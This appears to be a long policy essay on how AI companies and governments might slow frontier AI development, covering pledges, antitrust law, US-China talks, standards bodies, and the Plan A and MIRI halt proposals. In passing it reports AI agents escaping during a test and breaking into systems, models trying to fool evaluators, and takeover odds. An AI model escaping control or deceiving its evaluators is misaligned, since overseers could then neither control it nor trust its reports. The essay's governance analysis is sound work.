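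A company that promises to act only if its rivals do the same doesn't risk losing its lead, but such a promise is also very easy to make. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival will always refuse. Whether that is right depends on the kind of race the companies are in. Good evidence of compliance might be enough if each company would rather keep its promise as long as the others do (a trust dilemma), but the promises would need to be backed by penalties if each would gain by breaking its own whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma).

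Embedded evaluators could supply some of the evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could hardly have learned that from published models. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies have not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. A pause would also have to cover developers in several countries, and someone would have to decide what triggers it and when it ends.

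### Competing on safety

Amodei's older strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", needs no agreement. He explains it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure.

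OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators fits this account well. But the strategy works best for the leading company, and staying in the lead speeds up everyone else, as Amodei admits. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is then racing towards both safety and superintelligence, which is not worthwhile if even the safest company isn't safe enough. Competition also spreads practices that recruits and customers can see and like, but it does much less to make a company accept an expensive delay inside its laboratory.

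### Common standards and the antitrust problem

AI companies would have to bind one another to limits that hurt their business, and American law may forbid this. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the good and bad effects of an agreement between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause could be treated as one of these because it is, in form, a promise by competitors not to make or sell new products.

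Felstead assesses the legal risk of several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a safety test, its developer pauses work on similar models, and other developers then do the same. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. If the companies sign a contract with each other, the risk is high. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk is in between. The features that would make the pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

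Arguing that an agreement improves safety may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. The US Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. AI companies might persuade a court that their case is different, but they would risk years of litigation and triple damages. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Constantin points out that the EU has granted no individual exemptions of this kind since 2004, so an American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe.

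In practice, AI developers have agreed on much less. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, a team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee it all. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names several executives who attended without signing, including Microsoft's. None of the promises limits the speed of AI development, so Nvidia's Jensen Huang could sign even though he considers the risks overblown.

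OpenAI has proposed more substantive standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

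To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Raising that probability to 1 in 10 lowers the perplexity to 10, so lower is better. Perplexity is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and divides it into words the same way. But further training by trial and error can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss some of the most dangerous progress.

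OpenAI gives no figure for any threshold. It says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply similar standards.

### Asking for binding rules

If Congress required companies to stop at certain thresholds, Felstead notes, the antitrust problem would largely go away, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines such a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles, which would apply only to the leading developers:

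1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block the training, internal use or release of dangerous ones.
3. Every leading company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work.
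5. Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period limits runaway progress by capping the number of AI generations per year. If every generation had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and the wait of only 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow 26. Even four large jumps a year would be extremely fast. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, similarly objects that the proposals would still let progress accelerate dramatically from its current pace.

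Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models case by case. They expect regulators to end up approving dangerous work, because nobody knows how to reliably predict how dangerous a new model will be. This objection applies equally to OpenAI's thresholds. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence instead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no argument in the essay for that last belief, which matters most because readers who don't share it will see pacing as a slower route to the same disaster rather than as sensible caution.

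### Whether the companies mean it

Anthropic presents its measures as experiments and can drop them. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders cannot check when the company originally planned to start training, and that its stock market filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Meanwhile, the company released its products as usual.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes the second essay but distrusts the company. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Lobbying is more telling than an essay because it costs money and can change the law. Amodei now says that passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities, and he opposes overriding stronger state laws. Critics can check his word against what Anthropic supports in the next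 Congress.

Pressure from investors is one reason to expect developers to backslide. When Anthropic went public in November, it raised $81 billion and warned buyers that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Altman, by contrast, put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027, citing safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, but the market's reaction so far is hard to interpret because funds that track a major share index had to buy the shares that same day. A delay that let a rival take Anthropic's customers would be a harder test of investors' support.

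David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newcomers, and told the companies to stop pretending they needed permission to slow down. He said they also wanted to avoid being sued over a damaging cyberattack. Amodei's proposals partly address the charge of protectionism, since they exempt smaller companies and leave large ones fully liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Fear of lawsuits, though selfish, also gives companies a reason to be careful, and probably a more durable one than public spirit. Sacks is right that a company can pause without permission, but it can't make its rivals pause too.

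### Washington and Beijing say no

Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown within two days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and wanted the companies to take the lead on safety. The accord that Trump signed two weeks later is consistent with these views, because it calls for caution from companies but not for a slowdown.

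*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". The state-backed *Global Times* described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes an article in *China Daily*, another state newspaper, that compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. The article also urged the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. Chinese regulators have also warned that AI might escape human control, so the dispute is more about the terms than about whether AI is dangerous.

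The Chinese complaint reflects a real tension in Amodei's plan. Chip controls give American companies time to slow down without losing their lead, but they also give Beijing a good reason to regard the slowdown as a trick. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down. A company cannot resolve that dilemma and can only urge its government to negotiate.

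### What developers can secure alone

Of the five conditions, developers can do most for the first, that people keep control of AI. They decide how to train a model, how closely to watch it and when to stop. Better security and a few extra months of research might prevent an accident. But the least careful company near the frontier could still cause one, and no developer can stop its customers from handing AI decisions they should make themselves.

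Companies can do little to prevent war, since rival states judge for themselves what threatens them. Publishing measures of AI progress, as OpenAI has begun to do, might correct some false alarms, but rivals would also learn how far behind they were.

Coordination among companies could add to the risk of a seizure of power. If six executives could set the pace of advanced AI, they would hold great power that nobody had voted to give them. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, supports Amodei's call but thinks the decision is too important to leave to the laboratories, according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. Evaluators who can publish their findings would make abuses harder to hide, but they would not give the public a way to remove the people responsible.

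Pacing does not by itself spread the gains. A company could charge poor countries less or give people abroad a share in its profits, but its next chief executive could reverse that decision. The safety promises have the same weakness, and their effect also depends on the company's market position. If Anthropic fell a year behind, it could keep every promise it had made and still have almost no influence over how the leading systems were built.

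## Limited agreements among states

AI companies that want a long slowdown need governments to negotiate it, and in the autumn of 2026 governments began to talk. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI accidents, dozens of leaders signed declarations, and scholars proposed new international bodies. But by December, states had signed nothing that limited how fast anyone could develop AI. These agreements could still help by preventing an accidental war or making a stronger agreement easier to reach.

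### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May, at a summit in Beijing, to start AI talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At their next summit, in Washington in September, both governments made two written promises. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents", in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry announced the same two measures as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

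The White House did not say when the channel would open or which incidents it was for, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Trump also ruled out anything more ambitious, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China while his country was ahead, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

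The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. The most striking result of the talks is the least well documented. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the version from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That version is vaguer and describes what Xi said, not what both leaders accepted. China's written account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which added that the United States had not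 yet published its own account.

Even a written promise about military AI would be hard to check. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target an AI proposes is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

### Why a hotline needs a definition

The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the new channel between the US and China to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, so neither government knows when to use the new channel.

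Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent inside a power company's computers. It might be a deliberate attack or an accident like the one at Hugging Face, and at first they consider the two equally likely. With a clear definition of which accidents must be reported, China might report 80% of accidents and falsely report 10% of its attacks as accidents. A call from Beijing would then lower the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 11%, and silence would raise it to 82%. Without a definition, China might report only 20% of accidents, while still misreporting 10% of attacks. A call would then lower the estimate only to 33%, and silence would raise it only to 53%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an agreed, clearly defined duty to report can make both calls and silence more informative.

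It also makes silence more alarming, which is dangerous when a government is silent because it does not know about an escape. OpenAI, for example, did not know at first about its own agents' break-in. A useful agreement would therefore have to specify how quickly developers must tell their governments about a possible escape and when governments must tell each other.

Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes how countries use the same categories for air accidents and near misses so they can compare records. Pilots and airlines report honest mistakes without fear that a court will use the reports against them, although regulators still punish gross negligence. Under similar rules, AI companies, which face lawsuits and nervous investors, might be more open about their mistakes.

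### Declarations by other states

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly. The first 22 signatories represented 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and the European Union. They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt open safety procedures, test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks.
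- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious accidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The Call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also contains no request for a slowdown, which should have made it easier to sign. The United States and China still did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, India and Japan at first. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that week. By late October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the Call.

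Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the whole approach is a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He says Europe and the United States could instead enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison. Governments could do this sooner, but it requires a willing American government and does not reach developers in China.

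On 9 November, France gathered governments and companies for a second declaration, the Paris Call. Six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The commitments are more practical than those in most declarations. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists a public collection of test results in a standard format, secure channels for whistleblowers, and ways for developers to shut their systems down. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

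Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the forefront of the discussions and to advance international standards, according to Libnanews. The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States or China could have any standard it disliked removed before agreeing to the rest.

China has been building a coalition of its own. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them poorer, according to Asia Times (2026). If each side develops its own tests for AI models, countries on one side may put little trust in the other's results.

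### Safety tests as the price of market access

States that don't build leading AI systems still buy them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU to act together. These countries would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies submitted to independent audits and tests before release.

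Rules like this often have effects beyond the states that make them. After the EU required phones to use one kind of charging port, Apple changed the iPhone everywhere, because making two versions would have been inconvenient. An AI company might likewise find it simplest to run one set of safety tests for the whole world.

The size of a coalition's market limits what it can demand of a company. Suppose the coalition's members supply a quarter of the company's profits. The company should accept tests that cost it a tenth of its profits, because leaving the market would cost more. But if the coalition demanded a long pause that let a rival take half the company's business everywhere, the company would do better to leave and keep the other three quarters of its profits. Market access is therefore good leverage for obtaining audits but not a slowdown.

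The coalition's threat would also hurt its own members if a leading company left. Their hospitals and businesses would lose the company's AI, and any member that quietly let the company back in would gain an advantage over the others. Some Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a ban on sales would not keep those models out. A rule that governed only sales would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents escaped during a test. To prevent accidents like that, the coalition would have to make market access depend on how a company behaves inside its laboratory.

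Hassabis's proposed American standards body would also rely on market access, since models would eventually have to pass its tests before release in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* objects that he does not explain how the body would make Chinese developers take part.

### A standards body without a treaty

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposed a body that would set safety standards and judge whether each country's laws met them. It would not send inspectors into companies, and he thinks governments could create it within months.

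His closest model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. FATF assesses each country's laws and regulators, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a blacklist. Members must make their banks check dealings with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that mishandles a risky client may face billions in fines and lose its access to dollars, so many banks stop doing business there. This gives the country a strong reason to change its laws, even if it never joined FATF. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards.

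An AI body could work in much the same way. Its standards might forbid the development of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside monitoring of companies, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. Laws are public, so it would be easy to check whether a country had adopted the standards. Members could then refuse to buy AI from countries that did not meet them, or refuse to sell those countries what they need to make AI. For example, the Netherlands might withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea might withhold memory chips. To check whether companies obeyed, the body would collect data from developers and from the firms that rent them compute.

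*Mutual recognition* would add a reward for meeting the common minimum. In aviation, two countries that both meet it accept each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots, so an airline doesn't have to repeat every test in each country where it lands. AI companies could pass one approved evaluation and sell in every member state. But aviation's rules rest on a treaty, signed in Chicago in 1944, and the rules for shipping, another of Trager's models, also rest on a treaty. Of his three main examples, only FATF shows standards spreading without one.

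These systems also fail in ways that would matter for AI. US regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and other countries largely relied on their judgement. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, before regulators grounded the model. In finance, good laws don't always prevent money laundering. Denmark belonged to FATF throughout the years when the Estonian branch of its largest bank handled about €200 billion for foreign customers, much of it suspicious. Financial regulators can learn from such a scandal and tighten the rules, but AI regulators might not get that chance if an AI escapes human control.

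Military projects are another gap. The Chicago treaty covers only civil aircraft, and governments would probably want the same exemption for military AI.

Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do. That is plausible for standards they would accept anyway, such as reporting accidents. For more demanding standards, the threat of a blacklist is weaker than in finance, where the United States itself backs the rules. Several of the countries that could withhold chip-making equipment from the United States rely on Washington for their defence and would hesitate to blacklist it.

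If the body succeeded, it would be a form of global governance, because other states would check compliance and punish violations. No treaty would have been signed, but American and Chinese leaders who object to outside limits might dislike the arrangement as much as they would a treaty.

### A pact for rivals who distrust each other

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group, thinks the United States and China could go further without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman argues that they need not agree about censorship, privacy or the values AI should serve. Wagman thinks they should begin with the risks that AI escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon, because either would harm both countries.

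She would have the two sides negotiate when to slow down, without trying to set the general speed of AI development. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to fool their evaluators, or a sudden jump in compute use. If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, each side would slow or pause specified work before the dangerous capability arrived.

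Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants only to make cheating unprofitable. If a state gains G by cheating unnoticed and loses F when others catch it, and they catch it with probability *q*, cheating does not pay when

*q*F > (1 − *q*)G

If a state has an even chance of being caught breaking an agreement, the penalty need only exceed what the state would gain by cheating. If others catch only one violation in five, the penalty must be more than four times the gain. The penalty can be much smaller at the stage of early warning signs, because a state that ignores one may gain a few weeks of progress, while a state that secretly finishes a superintelligence might gain control of the world.

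Wagman's pact requires somebody to decide when a warning sign has appeared, which is difficult. A jump in compute could mean a dangerous new model or a popular new product, and outsiders may never see a model trying to fool its evaluators. The country that would have to pause will also have a strong incentive to deny that the sign has appeared. So the pact can do without trust, but it still needs outside evidence, a referee and penalties that both sides believe in, which are the main parts of a verified treaty.

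### First steps or empty promises

Optimists can point to the ozone treaties. In 1985 states signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve their use of the main ones, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. They restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Eventually every UN member joined.

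The ozone agreement had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, the United States pushed for the cuts, and no country could dominate the others by secretly making refrigerants. Air sampling could also reveal cheating, but it can't reveal a secret AI project. In 2018 scientists reported from atmospheric measurements that somebody was again making a banned chemical. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

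Nuclear safeguards grew more slowly. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and it opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). No treaty required most states without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections of all their nuclear material until after 1970. When inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, states began to negotiate wider powers for them. According to the blog Continuations, the agency now combines routine visits with short-notice access when it has suspicions. A weak institution can become a strong one, but the IAEA took decades to do so and needed the alarm over Iraq's programme.

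The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging because the treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to open their arsenals to inspectors. Støre compared his proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). If the institution copied the nuclear arrangement exactly, it might inspect every country except the United States and China, the two whose AI matters most.

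Good evidence also supports the pessimistic reading. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* reports that the declaration from a 2025 summit was vaguer than the commitments made at two earlier ones, yet the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. Governments can also undo a real agreement. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large companies, and that the effort unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States.

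Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that governments produce principles faster than the institutions needed to apply them. This suggests judging international steps by whether they create lasting institutions. The 2024 summit in Seoul led to a network of national AI safety institutes, and the signatories of the Paris Call plan to use it for common evaluations two years later. That is modest progress, and the US-China channel will deserve the same credit once it has staff, a definition of an incident and a record of calls. Another declaration that AI must remain under human control would add very little unless it explained what that requires.

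Gradual progress toward an AI agreement may be too slow. The ozone negotiators moved from a framework to binding cuts in two years, and diplomats negotiating over AI might move as quickly if leaders were frightened enough. If they take as long as the nuclear negotiators did, advanced AI will probably arrive before they finish.

### How they measure up against the five conditions

Limited agreements could do most to prevent war. A working hotline would cost almost nothing and might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it would not help a government that correctly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

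Common tests and audits could also help people keep control of AI, mainly by bringing careless companies closer to the standard of careful ones. No state has yet promised to stop a project that fails these checks. The agreements also do not prevent governments from gradually handing decisions to machines, because nobody has defined the human oversight that leaders repeatedly endorse.

Limited agreements among states offer even less protection against a seizure of power. A dictator who personally approves every automated strike would keep the military promise Bessent described. The Tribune warns that talks between Washington and Beijing could turn into an effort to set rules for the other 191 UN members without including them. Whistleblower channels would help a little, at least in countries where it is safe to use them.

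The Call's signatories want to avoid widening the gap between countries, but they commit no money to doing so. A standards body could widen it. Trager acknowledges that FATF's grey list raises costs and cuts off investment for the countries on it. Similarly, a poor country with too few regulators could lose access to AI because it cannot afford to supervise it. Rich members could prevent this by paying for the regulators, much as they paid to help poor countries switch to new refrigerants.

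Agreements of this kind are easy to revise. FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, far faster than states could have amended a treaty. These agreements are also easy to abandon, and a safety standard that took years to spread could lose much of its force as soon as a new American president took office.

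## A verified agreement between the United States and China

None of the agreements that governments reached in 2026 limits how fast anyone may develop AI. A verified treaty would set such a limit and let the United States and China check each other's compliance. Two groups have worked out such a treaty in detail. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, wants the two powers to approach superintelligence slowly and in public. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want them to halt progress toward it, perhaps for decades.

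### Plan A, year by year

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which came out in July 2026 under the heading "AI 2040", presents its recommendations as a story. It assumes that the American government follows them, then tries to predict what would happen. The project chose this form because it thinks most AI policies look much worse once somebody tries to write a plausible account of how they would succeed.

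In the scenario, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened. Congress passes a weak transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 election, and in 2029 the president proposes a deal to China, which accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, defends this step in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He argues that China's leaders would have much the same fears as America's, and that an enforced tie would suit them because they are behind.

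The deal starts crudely. Large buyers and sellers of AI chips declare their transactions, each government sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and everyone stops training new models while existing ones go on serving customers. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario and its supplements, reports that by the end of the year each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Most other countries then join, and in 2030 research restarts under four principles:

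- *Buy time.* Developers may not let AI improve itself as fast as it can. They slow down whenever they lack good evidence that the next step is safe.
- *Open research.* Companies publish almost everything about how they train and improve their models. Customers' conversations stay private.
- *Many developers.* With methods public and progress slow, dozens of companies in many countries catch up, so no single company or president commands the only powerful AI.
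- *Reversibility.* If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since it began.

In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and progress pauses. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Around 2040, once researchers are satisfied that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and progress towards superintelligence resumes.

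This "slowdown" would still be the fastest economic change in history. Output in the story grows by about 50% in 2032, and governments eventually have to cap growth at one doubling a year. At that rate, the fiftyfold expansion that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn associated with abundance would take less than six years. AIs and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. Fees on compute and robots pay for a dividend to every American adult, rising from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. These figures come from the project's own economic model, and the project team is much more confident of the general picture than of the numbers.

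### The plans it ranks lower

The president in the story has other options in 2029. The project compares them as follows.

| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends its longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
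| C+ | The US regulates its own companies, without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | States halt the most advanced AI work | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors, estimated the times and the chances of a good result, assuming someone attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' guesses. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. By his estimates, making Plan A ten percentage points more likely and Plan D ten points less likely would raise the overall chance of a great future by about three points.

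The project calls Plan D atrocious. It expects developers racing that fast to lose control of their AI. If they kept control, a chief executive or president with an obedient superintelligence might be tempted to become a dictator, and other powers might start a war to prevent either outcome. Plan C gains a few months, which the project considers far too little for small, hurried safety teams. Negotiations fail under Plan C because China insists on inspecting American data centres and the United States refuses. Plan B gains more time but carries a high risk of war, and a government could easily carry out the sabotage but not the slowdown.

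The hardest choice is between Plan A and Plan S, a complete halt. The project says a halt might be better than Plan A, its own plan, and would be harder for regulators to botch because it is simpler. It still prefers Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so. The race would then start again, and researchers would have learnt less about alignment because they had lacked more advanced systems to study.

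The authors disagree about how dangerous the alternatives are. Two of them put the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt, another author, puts it at about 20%. Their estimates for Plan A range from 19% to 30%. These estimates may not be strictly comparable, but someone who shares Greenblatt's view of Plan C has little reason to choose Plan A to prevent a takeover. The case for Plan A would then have to be that it makes war or dictatorship less likely.

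### A halt instead of a slowdown

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that resembles Plan S. All four authors work at MIRI. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, which would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

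Every country would eventually have to take part. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two stopped together but left other countries unrestricted, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement's members would first offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, then turn to export controls, visa bans and economic sanctions. If a state still pursued superintelligence, they could escalate to other ways of disrupting its work.

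The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22, they may do as they like.

Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one, so cheating on this scale would be slow. The upper threshold is strict, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025. People could keep using existing models like it but could not train new ones.

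A limit on compute would not work for long by itself, because better methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that this number has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission.

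They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes compliance harder to check. Narrow uses, such as self-driving cars, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which seems feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

The ban has no end date. Leaders might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to take over. They could also insist on solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power first.

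### Where the two proposals disagree

Plan A needs AIs as capable as the best human experts, and the main dispute is whether people can use them safely. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, says that human researchers alone probably could not solve alignment in a decade. He says a billion trustworthy AIs thinking a hundred times faster might do it in a few years.

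Scher and colleagues call such a plan an irresponsible gamble. They argue that AIs at that level may be unable to solve alignment, or may not be trustworthy enough to try, and that more capable ones would be more useful but also more dangerous. To address this, Plan A would keep the AIs in sealed data centres, use rival AIs to monitor them, and allow the pause to continue until alignment is solved. But Kokotajlo himself warns that a clever, misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needed to.

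MIRI's caution is more convincing if a treaty can last. If it can last fifty years, there is little reason to depend on AIs that nobody fully trusts. If it will probably last only ten, a halt may only postpone the race, and it makes more sense to take some risk to learn, as the AI Futures Project is willing to do. No one has good evidence about how long such a treaty would last.

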